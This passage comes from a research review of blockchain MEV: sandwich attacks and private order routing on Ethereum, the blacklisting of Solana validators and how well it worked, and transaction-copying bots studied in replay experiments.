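Searchers still sandwiched private trades when they could see them. Private trades become readable when the network drops a block, and Heimbach and colleagues found 56,730 of these exposed trades between January 2024 and June 2026. Bots sandwiched 2,875 of them, or 5 percent, slightly more than the rate for public trades in late 2024. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different methods and periods, but searchers who had given up sandwich attacks would have left the exposed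 trades alone. From early 2025, some even watched discarded blocks for targets and attacked trades that had appeared nowhere else in public.

Attacks probably declined mainly because fewer trades were visible in time to attack. Heimbach and colleagues report that 60 percent of Ethereum swaps passed through the public mempool in mid-2023 and less than 20 percent in mid-2026. The exact size of the shift is uncertain because recordings of the mempool have gaps, and public trades missing from them aren't counted as public. But a fall of two thirds is large enough to explain much of the decline in attacks, even if bots attacked visible trades as often as before.

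### Sealed bids replace open auctions

Searchers had their own reasons for leaving the public mempool. Losing a priority gas auction cost them money, and the losers' failed transactions crowded blocks and raised fees for everyone else. *Flashbots*, a proposal by the organisation of the same name, set out a sealed auction that would relieve the congestion while remaining open to any searcher. Flashbots (2021) dates the first block to use the system to 29 December 2020.

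A searcher in this system sends a bundle, a short list of transactions in a fixed order, together with a payment for the miner. The bundle can include someone else's pending trade, so an attacker can specify which transactions come before and after it. A relay forwards the bundles to participating miners, who put the best-paying ones at the top of the block. Searchers don't see each other's bids. They pay nothing for a losing bundle, because the miner leaves it out of the block.

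Flashbots (2021) reported after three months that very high gas bids in the mempool had become rarer, while large payments through its system had increased. *The Evolution of Blockchain* (Capponi, Jia and Wang) reports that adoption had reached around 60 percent by July 2021.

Theory predicts that sealed bids in these auctions give more of the prize to the block producer. Capponi and colleagues found that the ratio of arbitrage bots' costs to their revenue rose by about a third after private channels appeared. Miners who joined these channels earned about 0.16 ether more per block, then worth about $500. Both results fit the prediction, although growing competition among bots could have had a similar effect.

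Miners could still read every bundle, and nothing technical prevented them from stealing a profitable one. In the discussion of *Flashbots*, a developer argued that miners would refrain because searchers could detect theft by monitoring the chain. A searcher who caught a miner could presumably stop sending bundles to that miner. If the argument is right, the public ledger protected the bots by restraining the miners, who were the intermediaries.

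Ordinary traders could also use private channels, but a model by Capponi and colleagues implies that a private channel does not eliminate front-running by itself. A private order executes only if the miner who produces the next block has joined the channel. But miners collect fees from bots that attack public orders, and they lose that income if all the targets use the channel. When the risk of attack is moderate, some miners therefore stay out, which keeps the channel unreliable enough that traders continue to broadcast publicly and risk being attacked. All miners join only if front-running is so severe that they would otherwise lose the trader's order altogether.

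### The intermediaries that grew around private orders

Block builders took over assembling most blocks when validators replaced miners in 2022. Azar, Casillas and Farboodi (2024), in *Information and Market Power in DeFi Intermediation*, trace the builders' role to searchers' need to hide profitable trades from rivals. In the paper's data, three of 167 builders earned more than half of all builder revenue.

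Azar and colleagues also tested whether private transactions give builders their power. A simple correlation would be misleading, because a builder chooses both the contents of its block and how much to bid for it. They therefore looked at hacks of crypto companies. Thieves send valuable private transactions to sell stolen tokens quickly and quietly, for reasons unrelated to the builder's strategy. From these episodes, the researchers estimate that a 1 percent increase in the value of a builder's private information raises its share of the profit by 1.4 percent. Hacks can also disturb markets in other ways, so the exact number is somewhat uncertain.

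The advantage seems to reinforce itself. *Who Wins Ethereum Block Building Auctions and Why?* (Öz, Sui and colleagues, 2024) found that three builders produced about 80 percent of the blocks sold in the main auction between October 2023 and March 2024. Builders with exclusive sources of transactions earned more, but searchers preferred to send transactions to builders that already won often, so a new builder would need exclusive sources and a record of winning at the same time. *How Exclusive are Ethereum Transactions?* (Pahari and Canidio, 2025) reports that by November 2025 the top three were producing more than 90 percent of blocks.

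Pahari and Canidio used the discarded blocks from 3 December 2024 to measure how much of the market's value was out of public view. They call a transaction exclusive if only one builder had it, and private if several builders had it but it never appeared in the public mempool. This was the split among transactions that eventually reached the ledger:

| Route | Transactions | Fees in ether | Share of fees |
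|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 4,124 | 0.74 | 5% |
| Private | 810 | 1.66 | 11% |
| Exclusive | 642 | 12.27 | 84% |

Almost three quarters of these transactions were visible in the public mempool during those minutes, but they paid only a twentieth of the fees.

Some of the exclusive transactions were near-copies that one searcher had sent to several builders. When Pahari and Canidio reclassified these as private, the exclusive share fell to 77.2 percent. A more serious limitation is that the sample covers less than eight minutes and comes from a relay with about 5 percent of the market. Beaverbuild, one of the largest builders, submitted 40 percent of candidate blocks across all relays but only 9 percent of those in the sample, so most of its exclusive transactions are missing. If every unidentified transaction in the winning blocks was exclusive, the exclusive share would be 87 percent. The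 84 percent figure is not a reliable average for Ethereum, but the gap between public and exclusive fees is so large that sampling error probably doesn't explain it.

Secret partnerships between searchers and builders explain only a small part of this. Only about 7 percent of the value of exclusive transactions on the ledger came from senders that dealt with a single builder. Most of the rest came from senders that gave different transactions to different builders.

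### Who uses the private routes

Mancino and Rezzoli combined recordings of the mempool with labels from ZeroMEV, a service that classifies Ethereum transactions. The following totals, summed from their figures for November and December 2024, show how far different groups had moved to sending transactions privately.

| Type of transaction | Public | Private | Private share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trade of a sandwich attack | 1,441 | 142,807 | 99% |
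| Arbitrage | 462 | 69,323 | 99% |
| Other swaps | 3,516,164 | 8,753,267 | 71% |
| Trades hit by sandwich attacks | 137,886 | 19,813 | 13% |
| Everything else, apart from minor categories | 46,904,559 | 16,605,250 | 26% |

The bots had almost completely stopped sending their own transactions through the public mempool, but they continued to read it for targets. Their victims were mostly people who still broadcast publicly. The mempool therefore exposed most victims' pending transactions but few of the bots', although the bots had more to hide.

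Ordinary transactions were also going private. Mancino and Rezzoli put the private share of all Ethereum transactions at 31.8 percent in November 2024, 34.8 percent in January 2025 and 50.1 percent in February. Millions of people are unlikely to have changed their behavior at once, but a change by one large wallet or trading service could produce the February jump. A fault in the recordings could also produce it, because Mancino and Rezzoli count a transaction as private whenever their source did not record it in the mempool.

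Wallets usually determine whether a transaction is sent publicly or privately. Canidio and Pahari point out that MetaMask, one of the most popular, sends its users' Ethereum transactions through its own private service by default. Other wallets don't let the user choose. Someone can therefore move from public to private trading without knowing that either route exists.

Private routes can delay users' transactions in ways the ledger does not show. Canidio and Pahari found that 21 percent of user transactions in their sample missed at least one block because they were in some candidate blocks but not in the winning one. About 30 percent of those delayed transactions had reached only one builder, whose block lost. This is hard to justify, because an ordinary user gains nothing from giving one builder exclusive access. In 12 cases, a transaction stayed with a single losing builder for two or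 three rounds and then appeared in the public mempool, where a bot sandwiched one of the 12.

### What victims did after an attack

If the public record helps people protect themselves, victims should change their behaviour after an attack. Mancino and Rezzoli followed 36,205 addresses for 60 days after each one's first public sandwich attack in their data. In that time, 13,473 of them (37.2 percent) sent a transaction privately for the first time. The researchers report that about 7.5 percent sent no transactions, although their address counts imply 5.8 percent. Some of the people behind these inactive addresses may have quit, and others may have opened a new address.

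Addresses that had been attacked more often were more likely to adopt private routing, and the share that did so exceeded 54 percent after the seventh attack. Mancino and Rezzoli interpret this as victims gradually learning about the danger and how to avoid it.

That interpretation is doubtful. The paper reports no comparison with similar traders whom bots had not attacked, and private routing was spreading anyway. Addresses that suffered more attacks also traded more, which gave them more chances to use a private route for any reason. A single private transaction counted as adoption, even if the trader then went back to the public mempool.

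Their data on losses are also evidence against individual learning. If victims had examined what happened to them, those who lost more should have been more likely to switch, but victims who switched and victims who did not had almost indistinguishable losses. Many victims also sent another transaction on the day of the attack, and Mancino and Rezzoli acknowledge that these traders may never have noticed it. A sandwich victim receives the tokens they ordered at a price they had agreed to accept, so the attack is hard to notice without specialist tools.

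Capponi and colleagues offer somewhat better evidence that users respond to risk. In their 2021 data, a 1 percent increase in the probability of front-running was associated with a 0.6 percent increase in the share of vulnerable trades sent privately. This is also a correlation, and it doesn't show whether traders looked up the risk themselves or software chose the route for them.

The record probably helped many traders indirectly. Researchers used it to measure the attacks, and their measurements may have given wallet developers a reason to offer protection and a way to advertise it, but none of these studies traces a wallet's decision back to the measurements. The 37 percent is best read as the share of victims who began to use private routes for any reason, not just because of what they learned from the ledger.

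### Attacks on private transactions

Private routing made traders much safer from attack on average. After further checks on the labels, Mancino and Rezzoli confirmed 123,030 public victims and 3,126 private ones in November and December 2024. The attack rate was about 3.4 percent for public swaps and less than 0.04 percent for private ones. The benefit to an ordinary trader is smaller than these rates suggest, because many of the private swaps were made by bots that were never likely victims.

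Sending transactions privately did not make them completely safe. Heimbach and colleagues found 30,607 sandwich attacks on private Ethereum transactions between mid-2024 and mid-2026, carried out by seven bots that specialised in such attacks. Similarities in the bots' code and address histories suggest that one entity controlled them all. The bots were mostly active one after another. Attacks peaked in April 2026, at a weekly average of 698 a day.

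In the public mempool, an attacker can bundle its own trades directly around the victim's. In these attacks on private orders, the attacker seems to have known that a trade was coming but not exactly where it would land, so it placed its own trades and hoped that the victim's would fall between them. A median of 58 other transactions separated the attacker's first trade from the victim's, and a median of 131 separated the victim's from the attacker's last. About 92 percent of the attacks made money before fees, compared with 99 percent of the public ones. Fees took more than half of the proceeds and left about $255,000 over the whole period. That is a small profit for so much effort, which suggests that the protection made attacks harder.

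The count of 30,607 leaves out bots that mostly attack public trades and only sometimes private ones. Heimbach and colleagues required at least 66 percent of a bot's attacks to involve only private victims. Seven bots met that threshold, 15 would have met a 50 percent threshold, and 31 passed every other test. The conclusion that a single entity was responsible therefore applies only to bots that specialize in attacking private trades.

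Mancino and Rezzoli did not apply such a filter. They attributed about 65 percent of their 2,932 private attacks to one bot, which a block explorer links to the name jaredfromsubway.eth. They suggest that private channels may have been compromised or that an insider was colluding with the attacker. It is also possible that the mempool recordings simply missed some public transactions, in which case the busiest attacker of public trades would also appear to be the busiest attacker of private ones. Mancino and Rezzoli checked whether dropped blocks could explain the result and found only eight cases, but that check does not address missed recordings. Heimbach and colleagues excluded hours with poor data and checked their labels against a second collection, so their evidence that private orders leaked is stronger.

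### Order-flow auctions as a possible leak

Block builders were the obvious suspects because they read private transactions in full. Heimbach and colleagues compared each builder's share of the attacks with its share of blocks and found no builder with a disproportionate share of attacks. It is therefore unlikely that a builder was favouring the attacks in its own blocks. A builder could still have passed information to a bot that then sent its attacks to every builder.

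Order-flow auctions offer private traders some money back. A trader sends an order to the auction service, which shows some or all of it to searchers. The searchers bid for the right to trade immediately after the order, when it has moved the price and created an arbitrage opportunity. Most of the winning bid goes to the trader, and Öz and colleagues report refunds of up to 90 percent. The service rejects bids that would harm the trader, but it has to reveal something about the order so that searchers can bid.

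About two thirds of the victims of successful private attacks appear in the records of at least one of four such services. Heimbach and colleagues identify two ways in which information might have escaped:

- MEV-Share, which Flashbots runs, and MEVBlocker conceal different details of an order. Some traders' orders appeared in both, so a searcher who compared the feeds could learn more than either service intended to reveal. This combination accounts for 28 percent of the victims traced to a service.
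- Blink shows complete orders to searchers whom it has approved, and relies on them not to misuse what they see. Its records include 62 percent of the traced victims, and a third of the traced victims appear in no other service's records.

The attacker also seems to have changed its source of victims as the market changed. The two largest bots of 2024 had victims in the records of MEV-Share and MEVBlocker but none in Blink's, while 74 percent of the largest later bot's victims were in Blink's. However, Blink's data begin only in August 2025, so the lack of 2024 victims there is weak evidence of a change.

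None of this proves that a particular service leaked a particular order. A popular service will appear in many victims' records even if it leaked nothing, so it would help to know how many orders passed through each service without being attacked. Heimbach and colleagues say that another, unobserved source could have revealed the Blink orders. More than a third of the victims in all attempted attacks match no service. The evidence does show that many supposedly hidden orders were visible to some searchers before the orders executed.

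Many victims also had little to gain from taking part in the auctions. For victims whose trade was in the same block where the attack began, Heimbach and colleagues looked for arbitrage that could have earned the trader a refund. They ruled it out for 62 percent of these victims and found a direct opportunity large enough to cover its gas costs for only 1.5 percent. If the orders did leak through the auctions, most of these traders accepted the risk of exposure for a refund they were unlikely to get.

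### Self-protection or a loss of oversight

One could read this history as a success for transparency, in which public data revealed the sandwich attack, developers built defences, traders adopted them, and attacks on public orders fell. One could also read it as a failure, in which total visibility made the public market so dangerous that bots and traders moved to a few companies that outsiders cannot inspect.

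The evidence supports parts of both accounts. Traders who went private were safer, and it would be unreasonable to ask them to stay in the mempool for researchers' benefit. But the public record did not make the bots behave better. The number of attacks fell when targets disappeared from public view, and bots attacked private trades whenever those became visible. The success story also depends on victims learning from the record, and the evidence that they did is weak.

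The pessimistic account also needs a qualification. Visibility before execution drove people away from the mempool, and nothing here suggests that searchers left to avoid being identified afterwards. Researchers could still use completed trades to count attacks and link bots to each other. But they could no longer see the bids, the routes or who knew about an order in advance, all of which they would need to assign responsibility when a private order leaks.

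Showing an order to fewer bots can make attacks more profitable for the bots that still see it. Some trades exposed in dropped blocks reappeared in the public mempool before they executed, and many bots competed to attack them. Fees took 76 percent of the attackers' proceeds, and the median attack netted one cent. When a trade was visible only in the dropped block, fees took 11 percent and the median attack netted $37. Five bots accounted for 82 percent of the victims in that second group. The fee and profit figures cover only the attacks for which Heimbach and colleagues could separate the fees, which were fewer than half, but the difference is large. Competition among the bots mostly transferred the proceeds to whoever produced the block, without sparing the victims.

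Outsiders who want to investigate such cases now depend on the companies involved. Heimbach and colleagues could see from the ledger that someone had attacked private orders, but they needed the services' own records to look for the leak. Blink publishes no record of its orders, so they used internal data that Flashbots supplied from BuilderNet, a block-building network. Flashbots also runs MEV-Share, a competing auction, and employs one of the paper's authors. The findings still deserve to be taken seriously, because they are careful and implicate MEV-Share as well. But another researcher could not repeat the search for the leak from the public ledger alone.

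## Before and after penalties: the removal of Solana validators

Solana is the closest case to a test of what penalties add to visibility. Its ledger records which validator produced each block, so anyone can calculate how often sandwich attacks occur in a validator's blocks without knowing who runs the bots. From June 2024, organisations that had been funding validators withdrew the money from those they linked to attacks. Heimbach and colleagues counted 28.0 million sandwich attacks on Solana from July 2023 to June 2026. The 8,631 bots responsible made about $345 million after fees, although a typical attack earned around $3.

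### How a validator depends on other people's stake

Solana divides time into slots of about 0.4 seconds and assigns each slot a leader, the validator that produces its block. Each leader gets four slots in a row. Validators with more staked SOL, Solana's currency, lead more often. Most of that SOL belongs to other people, who delegate it to the validator. The validator takes a commission on their rewards and collects fees and tips from the blocks it produces. A validator that loses half its stake leads about half as many slots and has about half as many chances to profit from them, whether honestly or dishonestly.

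The Solana Foundation, the non-profit that supports the network, delegates SOL to smaller validators. Blockworks' *Solana Foundation begins pruning validators from delegation program* explains that validators who pass identity checks also get help with their voting costs for a year. Helius' *The Solana Foundation Delegation Program & the Challenges Facing Long-tail Validators* estimates that about 897 validators, or 57 percent of the total, would struggle to stay profitable if the delegation programme ended abruptly. Marinade and JitoSOL, two other large sources of stake, pool SOL from many holders and distribute it among validators.

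Marinade distributes much of its stake by auction, and validators that profited from sandwich attacks could afford to bid more. Marinade's *Democratizing MEV* acknowledges that they used their profits this way. Excluding them would therefore lower depositors' annual yield, by an estimated 0.9 percentage points on average and 4.5 at worst, according to SolanaFloor's *Marinade DAO Proposes Blocklisting 73 Validators to Combat Sandwich Attacks on Solana* (2025). In the forum discussion of *Introduction of a New Penalty Mechanism for Sandwich Attackers*, one participant argued that only sandwich attacks could pay for the winning bids and that Marinade should abolish the auction. The auction did give validators a reason to carry out sandwich attacks, but these were not the only way to fund a winning bid, since some companies willingly run validators at a loss to support their other products.

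### The interventions of 2024 and 2025

Solana has no built-in public mempool. Senders forward each transaction to a few upcoming leaders, which limits who can see it in advance. Jito Labs, which develops software for validators, had added something close to a public mempool. Validators could choose to receive transactions through a relay that held each one for up to 200 milliseconds while searchers watched the incoming transactions.

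Jito Labs closed this mempool on 8 March 2024. It had first tried to reject sandwich attacks, but the effort became a "cat-and-mouse game with MEV searchers", according to its statement in CoinDesk's *Solana Client Developer Jito Ends 'Mempool' Function* (2024). Closing the mempool cost the company considerable revenue. Helius' *Solana MEV Report* found that the closure immediately reduced harmful activity but encouraged others to set up private mempools, which showed pending transactions only to selected searchers.

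In June 2024, the Solana Foundation removed 32 validators in these private mempools, with 1.5 million SOL between them, from its delegation programme, according to ForkLog's *Majority of Blocked Solana Validators Were Russian, Reports Suggest*, which cites CoinDesk. Tim Garcia, the Foundation's head of validator relations, wrote that "decisions in this matter are final" in an announcement quoted in SolanaFloor's *Solana Foundation Defends Users Against Sandwich Attacks* (2024). The Foundation could not expel the validators from the network, so they could still produce blocks with stake from elsewhere.

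Some people objected to the Foundation using its money this way. Unchained (2024) quotes a critic who thought the Foundation was imposing its opinions on validators when it should have been improving the protocol. Thalita Franklin of the staking company Chorus One replied that the removals would raise awareness and prompt others to act.

Other stake providers did act, but slowly. Jito Labs found that about 10 percent of the validators in the JitoSOL pool were participating in private mempools. The pool cut off the listed validators on 25 September 2024, according to *JIP-4* from Jito DAO, the body of token holders that governs the pool. Marinade kept its auction open to such validators for several more months, during which the validators it later flagged held between 2 and 20 percent of the stake it distributed. An offender that lost one provider's stake could therefore replace it with another's,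 and could use the proceeds of its attacks to outbid honest validators. Marinade blocked 73 validators in February 2025.

In spring 2025, a new investigation found that about 14 percent of JitoSOL's validators were taking part in private mempools. SolanaFloor reported that the resulting list had more than 220 validators. In the discussion of Jito DAO's *JIP-15*, a forum member calculated that 33 of them held 2.45 million SOL of the pool's stake, about 15 percent of the total. The rest presumably had little or no JitoSOL stake to lose. The ban lasted 50 epochs, or roughly 100 days.

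Jito DAO then replaced one-off votes with a standing rule and a committee to apply it. The committee blacklisted 28 validators in its first round and another 15 on 22 October 2025. The second round followed a report by the researchers GhostLogs, according to Vasileva's *Jito cracks down on Solana validators after on-chain report exposes MEV abuse*.

### From an unusual rate to an accusation

A validator that leads more slots will naturally have more attacks in its blocks, so a raw count is no use for finding offenders. Heimbach and colleagues compare the rate of attacks in a leader's slots with the rate in neighbouring slots led by others. Market conditions are nearly the same a second or two apart, so a persistent gap suggests that something about the validator causes it. While the Jito mempool was open, the rates formed two clusters, as one would expect if only some validators had joined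 it.

The funders' rules are simpler. Under Jito DAO's *JIP-22*, the committee flags a validator if the share of its blocks containing attacks over ten epochs exceeds 25 percent or twice the median rate, whichever is higher. Marinade's *Blacklist Policy* sets the limit at 30 percent of blocks.

Chance is unlikely to explain a high rate for a validator with thousands of blocks. If the true rate were 10 percent and blocks were independent, the rate measured over 5,000 blocks would usually fall between 9 and 11 percent. It is harder to determine why the rate is high. The validator may be running the attacks, selling searchers access to transactions, or using a service whose operator does either without the validator's knowledge.

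A validator called Nam-dok-mai pleaded the last of these. It admitted to briefly connecting to a private mempool, but said the provider had claimed to engage only in arbitrage. It asked for an appeal and pointed out that it had not been on earlier lists. The working group removed some low-severity cases from the list but concluded that it had no mandate to hear appeals. Someone had also added at least one address by mistake, because anyone could edit the spreadsheet. One supporter of the ban wanted the group to be more than 99 percent certain about each validator. At exactly 99 percent certainty, a list of 220 would still contain about two innocent validators.

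Outsiders couldn't check all of the evidence. Jito Labs kept its 2024 detection method secret so that offenders could not learn to evade it, and asked a small working group to assess whether it was sound. Marinade said it used public tools and ledger data. Investigators faced a tradeoff, because publishing a detection method lets accused validators dispute it but also helps attackers evade it.

Exact thresholds are just as problematic. A forum member asked how Jito chose its 25 percent threshold, since validators that don't deliberately take part in sandwich attacks would rarely stay above 10 percent, or even 3 percent, for long. If so, a validator could deliberately take part in a moderate number of attacks without breaking the rule. An earlier version of Marinade's *Blacklist Policy* let Marinade list validators just below its limit at its own discretion. The current version replaces this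 discretion with automatic listing, which is fairer but gives attackers a fixed number to stay under.

Jito's committee may have removed validators whose attack rates were below its own 25 percent limit. Vasileva reports that the validators in the GhostLogs study had attacks in over 6 percent of their slots, and that some had cross-block attacks in up to 12.3 percent of their blocks. The committee may have used different figures, but these are far below the limit. Jito DAO's *Jito Blacklisting Policy*, a draft discussed in early 2026, flags rates above 25 percent "or" above twice the median. If the median were 3 percent, the draft would lower the threshold from the original rule's 25 percent to 6 percent.

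The committee describes its approach as "shoot first". It bans validators based on the data, and they have 14 days to appeal with evidence that the data are wrong or that they were not complicit. This is much faster than the votes, which took weeks, but validators who deny complicity have to prove a lack of knowledge. The committee's members stay anonymous to avoid reprisals.

### Attacks in each period

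Heimbach and colleagues divide the three years into five periods. They call a validator over-represented if its blocks contained more than 1.5 times as many attacks as expected from its share of blocks. In a tight attack, the bot's first trade, the victim's trade and the bot's last trade are consecutive in one block, while in a cross-block attack they are spread over more than one block.

| Period | Attacks per day | Share in over-represented validators' slots | Tight | Cross-block |
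|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jito mempool open, from July 2023 | 9,000 | 50% | 54% | 39% |
| Mempool closed, from March 2024 | 28,000 | 7% | 87% | 13% |
| Foundation removals, from June 2024 | 46,000 | 16% | 84% | 15% |
| Marinade blocklist, from February 2025 | 26,000 | 9% | 18% | 79% |
| JitoSOL delisting, from October 2025 | 20,000 | 2% | 1% | 96% |

Attacks fell sharply after Jito Labs closed the mempool, even though the average triples between the first two rows. The first period's average is low because there were few attacks before October 2023. By February 2024 there were more than 100,000 a day, and they peaked at about 125,000 just before the closure. The abrupt drop that followed is the clearest effect in the series, and it came from hiding pending transactions rather than from punishing anyone. Attacks grew again as private mempools spread.

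After the Foundation removed validators, the share in over-represented validators' slots rose from 7 to 16 percent, and the number of over-represented validators rose from 27 to 172. The removals may still have deterred some validators, but increases among others outweighed any such effect.

The later fall to 2 percent is more encouraging, but it accounts for only part of the decline in attacks. Multiplying the figures in the table gives about 7,400 attacks a day in over-represented validators' slots in the third period and 400 in the fifth. Attacks in other validators' slots fell from about 38,600 a day to 19,600. Nearly three quarters of the decline was therefore in other validators' slots, which penalties on over-represented validators can't easily explain.

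The measure also works less well for cross-block attacks, because no single validator is clearly responsible when the bot's trades and the victim's trade are in blocks by different leaders. A validator could leak a transaction and let the attack happen partly in other leaders' slots, which would raise their rates as well as its own. Because the measure is relative, it would fall to zero if attacks became equally common in everyone's blocks.

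Searchers probably changed the form of their attacks partly to avoid detection. Early tools looked for a purchase and a sale by the same account in the same or neighbouring slots. Around the time the mempool closed, more bots began to buy with one account, transfer the tokens to another and sell from there. From mid-2025 they increasingly split the purchase or sale into several trades, and such attacks made up about 6 percent of the total by mid-2026. They may also have split sales to get a better price. Jito's committee responded by adding data that covered a wider range of attack patterns.

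The dates make it difficult to attribute the changes to any single penalty. Heimbach and colleagues find that the link between attacks and particular validators largely disappeared around the start of 2025, about when Marinade held its vote. That vote came after JitoSOL's first blacklist, which the table does not list separately. Vasileva reports that 93 percent of attacks were already cross-block by the time of the October 2025 bans, so those bans did not cause that shift. They may have affected the ten most over-represented validators, which moved towards normal rates only from early 2026.

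Another change could also explain that. Jito had launched BAM, a system that decides the order of transactions on behalf of validators, and Jito Foundation's *October Monthly Roundup* (2025) reports that validators with more than 10 million SOL of stake were using it by then.

### Trading volume

The most serious confounder is trading volume. The table counts attacks per day, not per trade, so a busier market alone would raise the figures. Solana's boom in memecoins, tokens that people trade mainly as jokes or gambles, peaked in January 2025, just before the Marinade vote. A news item published alongside Vasileva's report put Solana's active addresses at around 3.3 million in late 2025, a little over a third of the January record.

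If trading fell anywhere near that much, the drop from 46,000 to 26,000 attacks a day could have happened without any penalties. Attacks rose after the Foundation's removals, but the market was also growing quickly, and attacks might have risen further without the removals. Active addresses are only a rough guide to the number of trades that bots could attack. A better test would divide attacks by the number of vulnerable trades and compare penalised validators with similar ones that kept their stake.

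Volume cannot explain why attacks became cross-block or less concentrated among validators. Those changes are better evidence that searchers and validators responded to something, plausibly the blacklists. There is therefore a stronger case that penalties changed where and how attacks took place than that they reduced the number of victims.

### Victims and their applications

As the link to validators weakened, victims became concentrated among users of a few of the applications that build and send transactions for traders. Users of one application, Axiom, made up 41.4 percent of victims in the second quarter of 2025 and more than 37 percent in every quarter after that. Their share of victims was 13.6 to 20.9 times their share of trades.

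Some of the excess arises because the figures count every possible victim when an attack encloses several. When Heimbach and colleagues counted only attacks with one victim, Axiom's typical ratio fell from 18.9 to 8.1, which is still high. Someone may be leaking orders as they travel from the application to the validator. But Axiom's users also trade many obscure tokens in small pools, where prices move easily and attacks are more profitable, so the ratio may be high without any wrongdoing by Axiom. Heimbach and colleagues do not determine which explanation is correct.

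Axiom tried to protect its users with a flag that prevents anyone from placing a trade ahead of theirs in the same Jito bundle. The flag was on 98.5 percent of the Axiom transactions that were attacked, but only 16.5 percent of the attacks on those transactions included a tip to Jito, so most attacks seem to have used routes that the flag doesn't cover.

Blacklists have little effect if the leak is in an application, because the Foundation, Marinade and JitoSOL penalize by withdrawing delegated stake, which an application does not need. The application's users could leave, but they would first need to notice the attacks and know that it was responsible.

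### Ethereum's automatic penalty

Ethereum punishes one kind of validator misconduct without a committee. Each validator signs its blocks and votes with a private key, and the protocol forbids it to sign two different blocks for the same slot or two contradictory votes. Anyone who finds such a pair can submit it as evidence. The network's software checks that the same key signed both messages and that they conflict, then takes part of the validator's deposit and removes the validator from the network. This penalty, called slashing, is larger if many validators commit the offence at about the same time, since that looks more like a coordinated attack than a mistake.

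The two messages are enough to prove the violation, and an outsider can repeat the check without estimating a normal rate, choosing a threshold or trusting a secret method. Ethereum's rule forbids the signatures themselves, regardless of intent, so an operator who accidentally runs the same key on two machines can be slashed just like an attacker. This is harsh, but careful operators can avoid it.

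An Ethereum validator cannot be slashed for producing a block that contains a sandwich attack, because the block is valid and does not prove that the validator did anything wrong. An accuser must show that three trades formed an attack and then that the validator helped, and both steps require judgement.

An Ethereum validator has also locked up a deposit before it breaks the rule, so the network can collect the penalty without anyone having to identify the operator. A funder who withdraws delegated stake takes away only future income, which the validator may be able to replace.

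Marinade tried to combine a deposit with statistical evidence. In June 2025, it announced that blacklisted validators would also forfeit money from a bond (Marinade, 2025). Under its current formula, the charge is between one and two times the auction's clearing price for that epoch, and a validator pays it only once per listing. A charge of this size is easy to collect, but it might seem modest to a validator that had been profiting from attacks for months. Validators can also still dispute the evidence, so Marinade still has to hear appeals.

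Jito's BAM uses a definite rule instead of a suspicious pattern. Validators that run BAM must execute the transactions it sends them in exactly the order given and add none of their own. A program can then find any departure by comparing the sequence BAM sent with the one the validator executed. The 2026 draft policy starts with manual reviews and warnings, because Jito is worried about false positives, and would move to automatic bans later. It also offers to remove validators from Jito's existing blacklists if they have run BAM for three epochs and promise to continue. Jito would readmit them because it could check how they ordered transactions, without having to decide whether they had reformed.

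## Copying: replay experiments and live copycats

An imitation bot can take the profit from someone else's good idea without understanding it, whereas a sandwich bot profits from a badly protected order.

The bot copies a pending transaction, makes itself the beneficiary, and first runs the copy on its own computer. This trial run is unusually reliable because the state of the blockchain fully determines what a transaction will do. If the copy makes money, the bot submits it and tries to get it executed before the original. When the bot succeeds, the original usually fails because the money it was meant to collect is gone.

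People can also copy a transaction after it has executed, though this is often pointless. An arbitrage trade closes the price gap that made it profitable, so a bot that repeats it a minute later earns nothing. A flaw in a smart contract, however, stays open until someone fixes it or the money runs out, and anyone can learn from a completed theft how to carry out the next. Sending a transaction privately protects it from imitation bots in the mempool, but anyone can still copy it after it executes.

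### Replaying 883 million transactions

The simplest form of imitation is easy to test on old data, because a computer with a full archive of Ethereum can recreate the blockchain's state at any past moment. Qin, Zhou and Gervais (2021), in *Quantifying Blockchain Extractable Value*, ran this test on all 883,023,232 Ethereum transactions from December 2018 to early August 2021. In each one, they replaced the sender's address with their own wherever it appeared, ran the copy at the point in the block where the original had executed, and exchanged any tokens it earned for ether. A transaction counted as copyable if they ended with more ether than they started with, after fees.

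They found 188,365 copyable transactions, or about one in 4,700, with a combined profit of 57,037 ether ($35.37 million). Most of these transactions paid whoever sent them. In the rest, the sender had written the beneficiary's address into the input data, where a copier could change it. 83 percent of the copies required no ether beyond the transaction fee.

Three transactions within nine blocks account for more than 41,529 ether, nearly three quarters of the total. They seem to have exploited a flawed contract. The remaining copies would have earned about 0.08 ether each on average.

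Very few of the copyable transactions were the bots' usual trades. Qin and colleagues had also identified 1,151,448 arbitrage trades and 31,057 liquidations in the same period. The simple method could copy only 1,268 of the arbitrage trades and 443 of the liquidations, for a combined profit of about $186,000. Searchers had presumably protected themselves already, so simple copying was mostly a danger to people who did not know about it. A searcher can write a contract that accepts calls only from the searcher's own address, or store the beneficiary's address inside the contract so that changing the input data does not redirect the profit.

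### Copying protected trades

A contract that rejects unauthorized addresses stops a bot that only swaps addresses. *The Blockchain Imitation Game* (Qin, Livshits and colleagues, 2023) tested whether it would also stop a more capable bot, using a system called APE. When a simple copy fails, APE compares its execution with the original's to find where they diverge. It then builds its own version of the trader's contract without the obstacle and directs the proceeds to the copier. APE does this without any information about the trade's purpose. It takes 0.07 seconds on average, and Ethereum's blocks were about 13 seconds apart at the time.

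The researchers ran APE on transactions from August 2021 to July 2022 on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain, a similar network with lower fees.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions tested | 431 million | 2,367 million |
| Copyable by swapping addresses | 43,979 (0.0102%) | 516,128 (0.0218%) |
| Copyable only by APE | 26,127 (0.0061%) | 52,799 (0.0022%) |
| Profit from swapping addresses | $13.87 million | $13.25 million |
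| Additional profit from APE | $135.08 million | $29.45 million |

Simple copying worked on about 0.02 percent of Ethereum transactions in the earlier study and half that share in this one. The two studies count costs slightly differently, but the fall is consistent with the researchers' remark that traders had quickly adopted defences. The defences had also protected the more valuable transactions from simple copying. The average simple copy on Ethereum earned $315, compared with $5,170 for the average copy that needed APE.

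APE would have made most of its money by getting to victims' funds before thieves did, and only a small part by copying ordinary trades. The researchers examined the 100 most profitable transactions that APE copied on Ethereum, which account for 84 percent of its profit there. Of these, 29 belonged to known attacks on smart contracts and were worth $73.74 million. Another 55 were arbitrage trades and liquidations, worth $8.66 million together.

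A further $30.23 million came from flaws that nobody had reported. Nearly all of it passed through one contract, which held deposits until its owner moved them to a vault. The contract had a flaw, publicly readable for months, that let anyone send the money elsewhere. APE found the flaw, in effect, by copying one of the owner's routine transfers and substituting a vault of its own. The owners of such contracts were all anonymous, so the researchers tried to warn them through a messaging service for blockchain addresses, but by then the contracts were empty.

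### Why simulated profits are too high

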